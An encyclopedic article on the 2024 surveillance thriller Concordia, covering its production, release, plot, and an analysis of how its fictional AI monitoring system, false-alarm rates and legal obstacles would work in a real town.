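# Concordia (2024 television series): a model town run and watched by AI

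## What is Concordia, and who made it?

*Concordia* is a six-part thriller from 2024 about a Swedish town where cameras and an AI system watch the residents for their own good. Frank Doelger, formerly an executive producer on *Game of Thrones*, had overall creative charge as showrunner. The German public broadcaster ZDF backed the series together with France Télévisions, the Middle Eastern broadcaster MBC and the streaming service Hulu Japan. It is in English, and each episode lasts about 45 minutes.

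Twenty years before the story opens, 22 children died in a school shooting in Skällrea, a struggling town near Gothenburg. The businesswoman Juliane Ericksen persuaded residents that cameras and AI could prevent another shooting, and Skällrea became Concordia. ZDF Studios (2023), in the sales catalogue *Selection Spring/Summer 2023*, describes Concordia as a town with no crime, no unemployment and safe schools. As the twentieth anniversary approaches, Juliane is about to export the system to Kopwitz, a fictional town in Saxony, Germany. With nine days to go, according to ZDF Studios' next catalogue, *Selection Fall / Winter 2023/24* (2023), someone kills an employee at the town's headquarters, which is Concordia's first murder. It then emerges that a hacker has broken into the AI system, which everyone had thought impenetrable. Suspicion falls on the Faceless, an activist group that opposes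 all surveillance, but the investigators also discover a secret about the shooting, which the publicity calls the town's "original sin".

### The main characters

Juliane (Christiane Paul) is Concordia's founder and chief executive. According to *Hack race*, an interview feature by Edwards (2023) for the trade magazine *Drama Quarterly*, she left East Germany for Sweden after the Berlin Wall came down and met a man who shared her belief that technology could make a better world. They moved to his run-down hometown to prove it, but he died before seeing the outcome. Their son Noah (Steven Sowah) is the town's ambassador, responsible for taking the model to other places.

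Isabelle Larsson (Nanna Blondell) leads the search for the killer. She gave up a career in law enforcement to work for Concordia, in the hope that AI could prevent crime altogether. She is also Noah's wife, according to the episode summaries in TheTVDB's *Concordia* entry, so she is investigating a project that her husband and mother-in-law run. She works with Thea Ryan (Ruth Bradley), a crisis-containment specialist whom the town brings in from London. Thea is a newcomer who needs everything explained, and Bradley told Edwards that she "plays the role of the audience". Thea is calm at work but much less so with her family, as she tries to look after a husband, a son and a mother with dementia by video call. Over the six episodes, Isabelle loses her faith in the town, while Thea begins to wonder whether Concordia might solve her own problems.

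A.J. Oba (Kento Nakajima), the chief technology officer, is in charge of the AI. tokyohive's *Sexy Zone's Nakajima Kento to make his overseas drama debut* (2022) describes him as a prodigy who finished a computer science degree at Stanford at 16. It also calls him the system's creator, but the spring 2023 catalogue credits Noah. Noah is the more likely creator, at least of the first version, because A.J. is 27 according to the publicity and so was about seven when the town began.

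The murdered employee is Oliver Miller (Louis Landau, according to Plex's *Concordia* page), an analyst who at first seems to be a lonely man with a video-game habit. Isabelle soon finds signs that Oliver was the hacker and that he had been meeting Elodie Cailleux (Alba Gaïa Bellugi), an outsider with links to the Faceless.

Leon, played by Jonas Nay, is the head of the Faceless. In the 2022 announcement, the character was called Moritz and had a lower rank, "senior operator". Older articles about the series still use the name Moritz. In ZDF's *Jonas Nay* interview, Nay said Leon believes that no form of surveillance is good, even when the people watching are kind. Nay agreed with this when it comes to private life, and said the part was attractive because it was unclear how far Leon would go in acting on the belief.

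### The company towns behind the idea

Doelger told Edwards he had long been fascinated by utopian communities and "the kind of people who make them". The feature gives three examples, all built by industrialists for their workers. Milton Hershey, the American chocolate manufacturer, founded a town and a school in Pennsylvania to create an "educated, healthy and happy workforce". The Cadbury family, also chocolate makers, built Bournville outside Birmingham to show what good housing among greenery could do for society. Carl Friedrich von Siemens developed Siemensstadt in Berlin to bring work, homes and nature together.

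The feature gets some dates wrong. It has Hershey founding both his school and his town in 1909, which is right for the school, but work on the town started in 1903. It also credits Bournville to John Cadbury in 1906, but he died in 1889, and his son George began the village in the 1890s. These errors don't affect Doelger's point that the towns were built in years of financial and cultural upheaval. Doelger saw the present as another such time and wondered what a twenty-first-century utopian society would look like. Edwards adds a less flattering modern parallel, the billionaires who buy islands, run their own hospitals and hire private armies.

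Much of the paternal employer survives in the series. Doelger said that Concordia's office cleaners have the same rights and healthcare as the chief executive, and the same schooling for their children. In one scene, a cleaner corrects a resident's pronunciation of ancient Greek. Doelger did not dwell on the fact that residents of a company town also depend on the firm that means well by them, and Juliane's title is chief executive. Hershey and Cadbury sold chocolate and built towns for the people who made it, whereas Juliane sells the town itself, and the catalogue openly uses the word "franchising". A murder there is therefore a commercial disaster as well as a crime, which is why a crisis manager arrives with the detectives.

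### Writing, money and final cut

Mike Walden and Nicholas Racz created the series and wrote it with Isla van Tricht. Walden had worked on *The Frankenstein Chronicles*, and Racz on the film *The Burial Society*. Barbara Eder directed the series. She had already made four episodes of *The Swarm*, the ocean thriller that Doelger produced for ZDF just before *Concordia*. These credits come from ZDF Studios (2022), in *Shooting starts on Intaglio Films' surveillance drama "Concordia"*, which also lists Ute Leonhardt, Rafferty Thwaites, Jan Wünschmann and Robert Franke as executive producers alongside Doelger.

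Development took three and a half years and, by Doelger's account, many drafts. Cineuropa's *Frank Doelger revela sus secretos de experto en Séries Mania Forum* (2022), a report on a talk at a French television festival, describes an early outline in which migrants and thousands of refugees have found a safe home in the town and foreign governments are courting its creators. The later sales summaries omit the refugees and emphasize the school shooting and the German launch. Writing continued through pre-production, and Doelger said that the right actor can change a character completely. He was looking for a Japanese actor when he received a video of performances by Nakajima, a member of the Japanese pop group Sexy Zone, who then got the part of A.J. Nakajima had started learning English only about two years earlier.

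The production company is Intaglio Films in Berlin, a joint venture of the distributor Beta Film and ZDF Studios, the commercial arm of ZDF. It makes international co-productions, in which several broadcasters share the cost of a budget that would strain any one of them. A common worry is that every partner will want changes, but Doelger told Edwards that the partners sent intelligent notes and then left the decisions to the production team. "We have final cut, which is really nice," Doelger said, meaning the right to decide what the finished version contains. There is no particular reason to doubt the claim, and Doelger had spoken just as warmly about the partners on *The Swarm*, several of whom were the same. Still, Doelger was speaking at a sales market where the series was on offer. ZDF, the leading broadcaster, also partly owned Intaglio through ZDF Studios, so the production team was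 some way from independent.

Regional public funders also supported the series. In 2022 they were Mitteldeutsche Medienförderung, Medienboard Berlin-Brandenburg and the Saxon State Chancellery, the office of Saxony's Minister President, who is the state's head of government and a target of the Faceless in the fifth episode. A year later, Beta Film's *MIPCOM Cannes to Host World Premiere Screening of Concordia* listed the Trentino Film Commission, from northern Italy, in place of the chancellery.

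### A bright town in the present

Filming was due to start in September 2022, and ZDF Studios announced the start of production on 17 October. It gave the locations as Rome, northern Italy and Leipzig, but a year later Beta Film listed Rome, Gothenburg and Leipzig. The exact split is unclear, but a fair amount of the series' Swedish town was filmed in Italy, and Nakajima's first day of shooting was in Rome.

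Doelger wanted the town to look bright and alive, without the rain and concrete that viewers may expect from surveillance stories. *Hack race* describes it as "not grey and moody" and "not a town that's dying or dead." The crew often shot against windows to fill the picture with light. People walk or cycle, and there are few cars. Doelger also wanted to film as much as possible on camera, with very few visual effects. Eder said the camera glides through the town with the characters, instead of looking at it from outside, so that the audience would believe the place could exist now. The town's appearance matters to the series' argument because viewers would have made up their minds about surveillance in the first five minutes if the town had looked sinister.

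The story takes place in 2024, and Edwards writes that all the technology behind the town exists today. That may be true of 2024, but the town's system is already twenty years old, so it dates from 2004, long before software could interpret live video from a whole town. *Concordia* is better described as an alternative present than as a near future, although it was marketed as "near-fi".

### Release

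Two screenings were advertised as the world premiere of the series. MIPCOM, the annual television market in Cannes, held the first for trade delegates in the Grand Auditorium on 17 October 2023, with Doelger, Paul and Bradley there to answer questions. Beta Film and World Screenings' *Concordia* listing both called it a "world premiere". The second was almost eight months later at Seriencamp, a German festival for television series. Seriencamp's *Concordia* page advertises an "exclusive world premiere" with Sowah present, and Deadline's *Frank Doelger On Creating 'Concordia's Utopian Setting, And The Darkness Just Beneath* (2024) repeats the claim and dates the screening to Thursday, 6 June 2024.

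SkyShowtime, a streaming service in parts of Europe, began showing the series on 23 May 2024, before the festival. Beta Film's *Emmy® award-winner Frank Doelger's social-technological thriller Concordia premieres exclusively on SkyShowtime* announced two new episodes every Thursday, which would have put the finale on the day of the Seriencamp premiere. TheTVDB instead lists single episodes from the third onwards, with the last on 27 June. The announcement is the better guide to the planned schedule, but it doesn't show whether SkyShowtime followed it.

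In Germany, ZDF released all six episodes on its free streaming service on 14 September 2024, together with a companion programme on how realistic the town is. The television broadcast followed on 20 and 21 October, with three episodes a night from 22:15.

The production partner was Hulu Japan, a Japanese-owned service separate from the American Hulu. In 2022, tokyohive reported that the series would be exclusive to Hulu in Japan. The Japanese film magazine SCREEN ONLINE called it a Hulu original when it ran an interview with Nakajima as the release there approached, probably in late 2024. Apple TV's *Concordia* page uses the same label in English, with Hulu Japan in the copyright line. There is no sign that the American Hulu carried the series, though the label could easily give English-speaking readers that impression.

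In June 2026, the availability tracker LetsFindMovie listed *Concordia* in Germany for rent or purchase from Apple and Amazon, but not on any subscription service. No announcement of a second season has come to light. LetsFindMovie labels the show a "returning series", while TVmaze, another database, lists its status as "To Be Determined", but neither site reports any new episodes.

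## How does the AI watch and run the town?

The AI watches Concordia, but people run it. The software records what residents do, picks out behaviour that looks dangerous or distressed, and alerts someone. People make every decision after that. Some of the publicity suggests the AI has a larger role. For example, the French summary of episode 1 on TheTVDB describes the whole town as run by an AI.

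### From the camera to the response

Cameras and microphones record every moment of residents' daily lives, according to TheTVDB's German synopsis. Seriencamp puts the number of cameras in the millions, which must be an exaggeration, since even one million would be 100 per person in a town of 10,000. The town also collects data from residents' bodies. According to Reel Mockery's *Concordia Series 1 Episode 1 Recap*, the investigators look into overnight trips that Oliver began making five months before his death. They can see that his heart rate and blood pressure rose on those nights and that he went 140 to 145 kilometres north, but not where he ended up. So some of the monitoring seems to continue well outside the town.

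A.J.'s algorithm sorts through the recordings. He tells Thea that he first developed it to read the minds of poker players, and that he needed only a few changes to make it flag suspicious looks and behaviour. The ZDF Studios sales catalogue credits the technology to Noah, so A.J.'s software presumably replaced an older version.

Reading poker players is much easier than reading a town. Everyone at the table is doing the same thing, and the software encounters the same few situations thousands of times. Players also show their cards at the end of many hands, so a programmer can check which readings were right. In a town, a man who looks tense on his way to work may be planning an attack or dreading a meeting, and if nothing happens, nobody learns whether the software misread him or he changed his mind. A.J.'s "few changes" would have to include some way for the software to learn without that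 kind of check.

When the algorithm flags a resident's behaviour, the flag goes to a department called Review and Confirm (R&C), where human analysts decide whether the behaviour needs action. The flag has no consequences for the resident until an analyst takes it seriously. Oliver was one of these analysts.

The clearest example is in Reel Mockery's *Concordia Series 1 Episode 4 Recap*. Late one night Peter Blom, a doctor who has just resigned from Concordia's board, is pacing at the memorial. The system registers a distress alert, and Mathilde, the lead data scientist, phones Isabelle, who is asleep. Noah overhears the call, tells Isabelle to stay in bed and goes himself. He has a short, cryptic conversation with Blom and offers to walk him home.

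Here the AI only detects that Blom is in distress and where he is. It can't make sure that the right person goes to help him. Mathilde picks Isabelle as the person to call, and Noah decides to go in her place. The alert is correct and the response is quick, but Blom is dead by the next day.

People can also overrule the system before it alerts anyone. In the last episode, Noah tells A.J. to ignore all emotional alerts, according to Reel Mockery's *Concordia Series 1 Episode 6 Finale Recap*. People can use the system for their own purposes too. In episode 1, A.J. notifies Juliane that someone has returned, and the screen shows a man called Edvin Claesson. It's unclear whether the software detected Claesson or A.J. was looking for him. Either way, the notification is about someone who interests the founder, and there is no sign of a crime or an emergency.

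### The safeguards

According to TheTVDB's German synopsis, the town promises residents that the recordings are secure, that nobody has access to them, and that the AI raises the alarm only to prevent crimes and save lives. The claim that nobody has access can't be literally true, because R&C analysts have to look at what the AI flags. In effect, the town promises to limit who may view the recordings and when.

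The most substantial of these is the court. The investigators need a judge's permission to review the stored footage of Oliver's death. When they learn that the system flagged nothing about Oliver, Thea wants to go back a whole year, but that requires a second authorization. Until they get it, they can use only the material the court has already released, which slows them down even though they have good reason to hurry.

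However, the court order requirement applies to viewing past material. R&C could hardly do its job if an analyst needed an order for each alert, since an attack would be over before a judge could rule. The court therefore does little to control everyday viewing of live material, which is the access Oliver abused. It also doesn't control what the company does with its own files. In episode 4, A.J. restricts Isabelle's access to Oliver's files and tells her that the matter is now an internal investigation. Juliane later admits that she was behind the restriction.

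Visitors have to accept a Concordia firewall, which is software that controls what data can enter and leave a device. Isabelle takes away Thea's electronic devices to install it soon after she arrives, so Thea has to let the company she has come to investigate put software on her phone. The firewall could protect visitors from hackers, and it presumably protects the town from anything they bring in.

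The review site Heaven of Horror points out that the town also collects data for reasons other than selling it. That rules out the most familiar commercial motive for surveillance, but Juliane still has another. She plans to sell the system to other towns, and a good record in Concordia is her best advertisement.

Episode 4 shows why the distinction between data and software matters. An article reveals that Fatemah Amin, the senior figure who sent Thea to Concordia, bought a facial recognition company with her then husband 25 years earlier. He later licensed its software to governments and companies with questionable records. Fatemah says she knew nothing about this and withdrew as soon as she found out. Licensing the software didn't require selling personal data. A town could likewise keep every recording private and still export its surveillance software to a buyer in a country without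 effective courts.

### Who holds power

In Reel Mockery's recaps of episodes 1, 4 and 6, the AI does not decide who gets a job, a school place or an operation, though it presumably would if it ran the town. An officer called Azeem Mahmoud handled the Miller family's move to Concordia after Oliver's father died. Oliver was on the fast track to an important position at headquarters, which sounds like a decision by managers. Thea receives a job offer and shows her husband a vacant house in the town. When Blom leaves the board, he nominates A.J. to replace him. Managers make these choices, and may well consult the AI's records when they do.

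Juliane's company holds most of the power. It owns the cameras, employs the analysts and controls access to the files. Its finances and the town's appear to be the same, since Juliane publishes "the city's financials" on Concordia's website when the press turns hostile. She worries about investors pulling out, and a board has some say over what she does. There is also a council, but in episode 1 it only waits for Noah to speak with it. None of the three recaps mentions residents voting on anything.

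Swedish courts still make decisions about the footage, and the Gothenburg police are formally in charge of the murder case. Isabelle tells Thea that her own role differs from a police officer's because Concordia prevents crimes rather than investigating them afterwards. But the police depend on the company for evidence. Thea insists that Concordia's team view the footage of Oliver's death before sharing it, and the delay annoys the Swedish investigator, Oskar Eklund. In an ordinary murder case, a company connected with the victim would not see the main evidence before the police.

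In Saxony, the company needs the support of a politician, Hanna Bremer. After Noah presents the plan for Kopwitz to a small audience, Bremer invites them to take part in the experiment. Juliane then promises to protect Bremer's career, because news of the murder is about to break. Bremer could still back out of the deal, which gives her more leverage over Juliane than anyone in Concordia seems to have. Even so, Juliane says in episode 4 that Kopwitz already has the foundation of the system, although transforming the town will take years.

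### What the town claims to have achieved

The publicity credits the town with full employment and equal schooling and healthcare, but its claims about crime differ. According to ZDF Studios' catalogue, the town has no crime and a booming economy. Edwards writes of "little crime", racial harmony, and high levels of happiness and health. TheTVDB's German synopsis says only that violent crime ended years ago. In episode 4, residents praise the healthcare, education and job opportunities, and some say surveillance saved their lives.

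Concordia's twenty years without a murder are a good result, but a less impressive one than they sound. Sweden has roughly one murder a year for every 100,000 people. If Concordia has 10,000 residents (an invented figure), an average Swedish community of that size would expect about two murders in twenty years and would have about a one in seven chance of having none. Plenty of small towns must therefore have gone twenty years without a murder and without any AI.

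It's also hard to tell which benefits come from the surveillance. The AI could plausibly prevent some attacks and get help to people who are ill or in despair. It might relieve families of some care. Thea tells her husband that if they move to Concordia, her mother, who has dementia, will no longer need someone to watch her around the clock. But jobs, and the chance for a cleaner to learn ancient Greek, come from money and policy, and they would probably reduce crime even if Juliane took down all the cameras. The residents are volunteers, so they may have been unusually law-abiding before they came.

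Nay similarly told ZDF that he thought many people would move to a town like Concordia for its healthcare, financial security and safety, especially if they had a badly paid job or lived in a dangerous area. He concluded that a society should try to keep people from becoming so dissatisfied, without using surveillance. The series makes this hard to judge because Juliane doesn't offer the welfare without the cameras.

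### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people, because serious crimes are rare. The numbers below are invented, except for the number of days in a year, and they are generous to A.J.

The AI assesses each of Concordia's 10,000 residents once a day, which comes to 3.65 million assessments a year. In ten of those assessments, the resident is about to commit a serious crime, and the AI flags nine of those ten. It also wrongly flags harmless residents in one of every 1,000 assessments of them.

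One in 1,000 sounds excellent, but one thousandth of 3.65 million is 3,650. The share of alarms that are real is:

real threats caught ÷ (real threats caught + false alarms) = 9 ÷ (9 + 3,650) ≈ 0.25%

So R&C receives about ten alarms a day, and only about one in 400 is a real threat. Making the algorithm ten times better at clearing innocent people would cut the false alarms to 365 a year, but still only about one alarm in 40 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the AI could make no more than one mistake in about 400,000 assessments of harmless people. A.J. could make the algorithm less sensitive, but then it would miss more of the ten real threats, which the town exists to prevent.

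Reducing real threats would also reduce the share of alarms that are real. If Concordia cut real threats from ten a year to one, there would still be 3,650 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 4,000 would be real. An analyst could work for a year without seeing a real threat and would naturally start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly.

This is why R&C has to see so much private life. The software can detect that a woman's face is tense and her heart is racing, but an analyst needs context to tell whether she is about to hurt someone, having an argument or watching a football match. If an analyst watched ten minutes on either side of each alarm, the department would watch more than 1,200 hours a year of people who had done nothing wrong, many of them at bad moments. Over twenty years, the average resident would be reviewed by mistake about seven times. People who are anxious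 or ill, or who have unusual manners, would be reviewed much more often.

A larger share of distress alerts than crime alerts would be correct, because far more people are upset on a given day than are about to commit a crime. A mistaken distress alert would also usually lead to nothing worse than an awkward visit. The software would therefore work better as a welfare service than as a crime-prevention service, although Juliane sold it to Skällrea as a way to stop the next shooting.

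Constant checking may also change how people act. Schabacher and Spallinger (2025), in *Human Activity Recognition*, treat software that recognizes behaviour on camera as a form of gatekeeping, which means controlling who may be where and when. Here the control also covers how people behave once they are there. A Concordia resident who has had two or three visits for looking agitated would have good reason to practise looking calm. That would spare the neighbours some worry, but it would also teach people with something to hide how to avoid detection.

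### Could a real town do this?

ZDF's companion programme, which TheTVDB lists as *The price of security - how real is "Concordia"?*, took up this question. Parts of the system exist. Mannheim, in south-western Germany, has 68 police cameras at five crime hotspots, and officers judge the software's alarms much as R&C does, according to the detectives' association BDK. But the software's task is narrower than A.J.'s. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance*, the city asked Fraunhofer, a research organization, to train algorithms to flag physical violence, which is visible on camera.

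Feelings and intentions are much harder to detect, and even better software can't read a feeling that the face doesn't show. In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons.

The law is a bigger obstacle. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. This means software that infers feelings or intentions from faces, voices or bodily signals. The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and Juliane would surely claim the safety one. It also bans predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality, and a suspicious look probably isn't objective enough evidence to exempt A.J.'s algorithm. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few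 serious purposes.

Data protection law requires consent to the use of health data to be explicit and freely given, and it is doubtful that residents consent freely if refusing means leaving town. Sweden or Germany could probably allow a voluntary distress alarm, or cameras like Mannheim's with a suitable legal basis, but not Concordia's entire system.

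## What does the murder reveal about the town?

In the last episode, Noah admits that he ordered Oliver Miller's murder, which at first looked like an attack on Concordia from outside. He ordered it after Oliver discovered what Juliane was hiding about the school shooting. Noah's confession and several other details of the ending appear only in Reel Mockery's recaps, the fullest accounts of the plot. TheTVDB's shorter summaries match the recaps on the main events.

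### A spy in the town

A Gothenburg police officer finds Oliver's body on the outskirts of Concordia. The killing looks like a gangland shooting, which is strange because Oliver had almost no criminal record. He had been bullied before he and his mother, Cathy, moved to the town, but he seemed to be flourishing there.

The first lead comes from Oliver's overnight trips. He usually left at about 10 p.m. and returned between 6 and 6:30 the next morning. His heart rate was raised on those nights, so Mathilde suggests looking into his dating history. The team finds footage of a date with Anna Perillo, who becomes uneasy when Oliver mentions hiking and surfing. She tells the investigators that he seemed to know too much about her. They begin to suspect that he was using the system to watch Anna, and perhaps everyone else in town. In the episode's last scene, an unidentified man watches footage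 of Oliver watching surfing videos.

In episode 2, according to TheTVDB, Juliane's team learns that Oliver had broken into the system, apparently to meet women. The main suspect in his murder is an outsider he had been seeing, who has since fled the country. She is evidently Elodie, who heads for a ferry in episode 1 with Tessa Vogel, a member of the Faceless. An anonymous group then publishes stolen footage of residents. By episode 3 the team knows that the group is the Faceless and, according to ZDF Studios, that Oliver had been leaking private data to it. Elodie had also worked on the breach, and later complains to Tessa that she feels used.

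Juliane has 24 hours to secure the system and save the Kopwitz launch. A.J. persuades the management to disconnect everything while his team closes the security gap. The plan works, and according to TheTVDB, Juliane publicly announces that the town runs properly even without the AI. This is an odd claim for her to make, because she is selling the AI. The shutdown doesn't prove much either way, since a town can manage briefly without a service it needs.

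### The second death

The sources differ slightly on what happens to the murder case in episode 4. ZDF Studios says the Gothenburg police close it and blame the Faceless, while Reel Mockery says the superiors of Oskar Eklund, the Swedish investigator, hand it to Interpol. Both could be right if the police thought they knew who was responsible and left Interpol to find them. Isabelle is frustrated, but Noah tells her Interpol is better equipped for the job. Juliane and Fatemah have already blamed the Faceless in an interview.

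Meanwhile, A.J. talks privately with Juliane, who goes straight to Peter Blom. Blom then resigns from the board. The recap doesn't include what A.J. told her, but it was probably about the video that Isabelle discovers in episode 5. According to TheTVDB, A.J. had already found it.

That night the system detects Blom's distress at the memorial, and Noah goes to him in Isabelle's place. Blom tells Noah that he always tried to do right by Juliane, and that he could have made things better but she wouldn't let him.

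The next morning, Isabelle finds that she can no longer open some of Oliver's files, so she visits Cathy and learns there that Oliver had been researching the shooting and Jesper Claesson, the teenager who carried it out. Blom had been treating Jesper and failed to see any warning of the attack. The discovery brings back memories that suggest Isabelle was somehow involved in the events.

Isabelle goes to see Jesper's grandfather, Edvin, but he is out. Soon afterwards she hears that Blom is dead and rushes to a lake, where a paramedic tells her that he killed himself. Reel Mockery questions this because rocks appear to have weighed the body down. The rocks are weak evidence of murder, since people who drown themselves sometimes use weights too. Edvin's account is more interesting. He tells Isabelle that Blom had contacted him the night before to ask for a meeting, but never came. Blom may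 have wanted to confess something, which would have given anyone protecting the secret a reason to stop him. Edvin himself thinks suicide is possible because of the burden Blom had been carrying.

### What Juliane was hiding

In episode 5, Isabelle looks into Oliver's life as a gamer, using a hard drive entrusted to Thea. She finds a video that Oliver had downloaded and hidden in the game, which shows a conversation between Blom and Juliane. Juliane admits the facts when Isabelle confronts her. TheTVDB describes the discovery as proof that Concordia's birth was "no coincidence", and its German summary of the finale says the town was built on a lie.

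It's much less clear what Juliane and Blom knew or did before the shooting. Blom was Jesper's doctor and missed the danger. Neither TheTVDB's summaries nor Reel Mockery's recaps of episodes 4 and 6 explain what they discuss in the video, or whether either had reason to expect an attack. "No coincidence" could mean that Juliane knew something in advance, or that she covered up Blom's mistake and used the tragedy to launch her project. Oskar points out that the conversation might fall under doctor–patient confidentiality, which doesn't settle the question. Juliane would be partly responsible for the deaths of 22 children only if she knew in advance.

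Even Blom's part in the story weakens Juliane's case to Skällrea for cameras and AI, because Jesper was already under a doctor's care. If he showed signs of what he was planning, a more careful doctor might have stopped him without cameras. If he showed none, A.J.'s algorithm would have had little to detect either. Juliane could reasonably reply that a doctor sees a patient for an hour at a time while the cameras run constantly, but she would have had to tell the residents about Blom to make that argument.

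### The finale

Thea unwittingly starts the final confrontation. When Noah visits her in the morning, she asks him to return the drive to headquarters, and he learns that Isabelle was looking at it the day before. He stops on the edge of town to watch what is on it. Later he phones A.J. with an order to ignore all emotional alerts, and he goes to see his mother.

Juliane admits at once that she had A.J. restrict Oliver's files. According to Reel Mockery, Noah then tells her that Oliver had brought him the discovery and asked for protection, and that he had Oliver killed instead. Juliane seems hurt less by the murder than by Noah's failure to ask for her help. Her reaction suggests that she hadn't known he was responsible. If so, she restricted the files to protect her own secret and ended up protecting her son as well.

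Noah's behaviour is harder to explain. He reacts with outrage to the drive's contents, although Oliver had already told him about the discovery. Perhaps Oliver told him only part of it, or perhaps Noah is putting on an act for A.J. He also misleads Isabelle. When he finds her packing, he says that he heard the truth from Juliane and had always suspected it deep down, but he doesn't mention Oliver. He argues that the shooting was twenty years ago and that exposing the secret now would ruin the chance to make something good of it. When Isabelle says she suspects Juliane was involved in Oliver's death, he apologizes and leaves.

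The gunman appears to have been Adrian Grant, who has been hunting for Tessa and Elodie and reporting to Noah and Thea. The two women are at the Faceless's compound with Leon, who has ordered the killing of the politician Hanna Bremer and now plans to kill Elodie. Tessa steals back her phone and switches it on. Marco Vieri, who has been following the group's online activity for Thea, is alerted and calls Adrian. Adrian sets out to kill Tessa, apparently on Noah's orders again.

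Before he arrives, Tessa tries to stop Leon from shooting Elodie and is shot in the struggle. Leon and Adrian then shoot at each other, and Leon is wounded but kills Adrian just as armed police storm the compound. The police take Leon and Tessa into custody, but Elodie gets away. Adrian's death is convenient for Noah, since Adrian could have testified about who hired him.

Blom's death remains unsolved, and the recap of Noah's confession mentions it only as "a different story". Oskar later tells Isabelle that Juliane's phone was nowhere near the lake, but Noah's had registered near the same mast as Blom's. A mast can cover several kilometres, and Noah had offered to walk Blom home the night before. The phone record therefore puts Noah in the area but doesn't show that he killed Blom.

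Isabelle seems to let Thea decide whether to pursue a prosecution. Thea, who by now wants to move her family to Concordia, tells Noah that she is more interested in the future. The new town in Germany officially opens, and Juliane gives a rousing speech about the school shooting and Concordia's mission. The last scene hints that the police are about to arrest Noah but doesn't confirm it. Even if they are, Thea may not be the one who reported him, since Oskar already knows about the phone record.

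### Did the AI fail?

When production began, Doelger described the founders as visionaries who think they finally have the technology for a new world. In Beta Film's *Shooting starts on Intaglio's surveillance drama "Concordia"*, he said they then discover that they can't keep evil out because it "comes from the inside". The plot supports his view on the main crimes, since an employee leaked the footage and the founder's son ordered the murder. The Faceless are dangerous outsiders, but they weren't responsible for Oliver's death. After only two episodes, Heaven of Horror similarly argued that the enemy is humans, not AI. The AI did miss things, though its mistakes are best considered separately from those of the people in charge.

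Oliver mostly evaded the AI. His job in R&C was to look at residents in private moments, so his spying would have looked much like his work. The AI may also have made a mistake, because it had five months of data on his night trips and raised no flag. But a man driving to see a lover, which was the investigators' first guess, would produce the same data, so a better algorithm might not have helped much.

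A simple check on the analysts would have been more useful. The system could log who watches which footage, and a supervisor could compare each viewing with an alert. Concordia seems to have discovered Oliver's spying only because he died. Staff at real surveillance agencies have also misused their access. In 2013 George Ellard, the inspector general of the US National Security Agency, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley about twelve cases of deliberate misuse in the previous ten years. In one case, someone searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on their first day of access, and an audit found the searches four days later.

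But the same spying also exposed Juliane, the founder, if the town's own cameras recorded the video, which seems likely but isn't certain. A log would have protected Anna, but it would also have helped Juliane find out who had seen the conversation. Concordia needed an outside body to which an analyst could safely report something like this. Without one, Oliver took it to Noah.

The killer evaded the AI too. Some footage is connected with Oliver's death, but it can't have shown the gunman clearly, or the investigators would have solved the case in the first episode. The town could monitor Oliver's heart rate outside its limits, but that couldn't identify the gunman. Cameras may push some crimes to places without them. Heaven of Horror notes that the victim lived in the city but did not die there, so Juliane could technically still claim that Concordia had never had a murder.

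The AI had another chance to prevent the killing while someone was planning it. Noah lived among the cameras, but none of the accounts mentions a warning about him. He knew the system unusually well, since he had probably created the first version. His job often took him out of town, so he may have evaded the system by giving Adrian the order on a business trip to Germany. If he gave it inside Concordia, the AI made its most serious error of the series.

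Juliane asked for the files to be restricted and A.J. carried out the request, so the AI was not at fault. They hid information that the system had already collected, but they didn't overrule the AI, since it had made no decision. More accurate software can't solve this problem, because better records are of no use to an investigator who can't open them.

Noah clearly overruled the AI when he told A.J. to ignore all emotional alerts. He gave the order after Blom died, so it didn't cause the death. The alert about Blom had worked, but the person who answered it may have been the person Blom most needed protection from. Noah probably only wanted to stop the system from reacting to his argument with his mother, but his order covered everyone in Concordia. Anyone who became suicidal that day might have received no help. One phone call was enough to switch off a service that residents had given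 up their privacy to get. This would have been much harder if the order had needed a second person's approval and someone outside the company had been notified automatically.

Finally, the company was investigating itself, and the AI played almost no part in this. Isabelle was honest, but she was married to the killer she was looking for. Noah received reports on the search for the two women from the man who had apparently shot Oliver. Thea came from outside, but Fatemah, one of Concordia's senior figures, had sent her. In episode 5, according to TheTVDB, Thea realized that Concordia had been spying on her family, and Noah admitted he was behind it. She still gave him the drive and later chose not to pursue him. By then she had personal reasons to want the town to survive.

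The Gothenburg police were more independent, but they relied on Concordia for much of their evidence and gave up the case too early. Oskar made progress at the end with traffic cameras and phone records, which he could check without Juliane's permission.

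## Does the series make a fair case for giving up privacy, and how was it received?

The series makes a better case for surveillance than television usually does. Residents know about the cameras, many of them chose to come, and they receive safety, schooling and healthcare in return. The case is weakest on consent, which covers fewer people than it seems to and rests partly on a false story. The town's opponents could have pressed this objection, but their leader orders killings instead.

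### The case for the town

In the first episode, several residents talk to an interviewer about life under surveillance. According to Reel Mockery, they like the town's openness and are content with round-the-clock monitoring as long as they know how the town gathers and uses their data. In the opening of the finale, some of the first residents recall the obstacles they overcame to make the town a success. The residents in both episodes all seem to have thought about the cameras and decided that giving up privacy is worth it. But people who hated the cameras would probably have left, so the interviews are weaker evidence than they seem.

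Jonas Nay, who plays the town's fiercest opponent, said in the ZDF interview that Concordia interested him because its residents want the surveillance and believe it makes their lives better. He called the usual appeal to safety a "Totschlag-Argument", German for an argument meant to end a discussion. Since the people are the state in a liberal democracy, he wondered at what point they need protecting from themselves. He could think of no good reason to watch people's private lives against their will, though he said he was open to hearing one.

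Nay thought the appeal of such a town could go beyond healthcare and safety. He said people have lived in the most absurd communes because it gave their lives meaning, and that some join sects or buy a cabin in Sweden with no electricity or toilet. The comparison with sects is awkward for Juliane because, although joining one can be a free choice, members are often the last to find out that the founder has lied to them.

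People outside Concordia lack complete privacy too. Nay said the algorithms of YouTube, Amazon and Instagram have a frightening amount of information about him, and that someone could misuse his phone to listen to him all day. He tapes over his laptop's webcam, has no voice assistant that he knows of and sometimes leaves his phone at home, but he admitted that this achieves little. Juliane could fairly reply that her residents know more about who is watching them than Nay does, and that they get good healthcare in return. Still, Nay can go out without his phone, while residents have to leave town to get away from the cameras.

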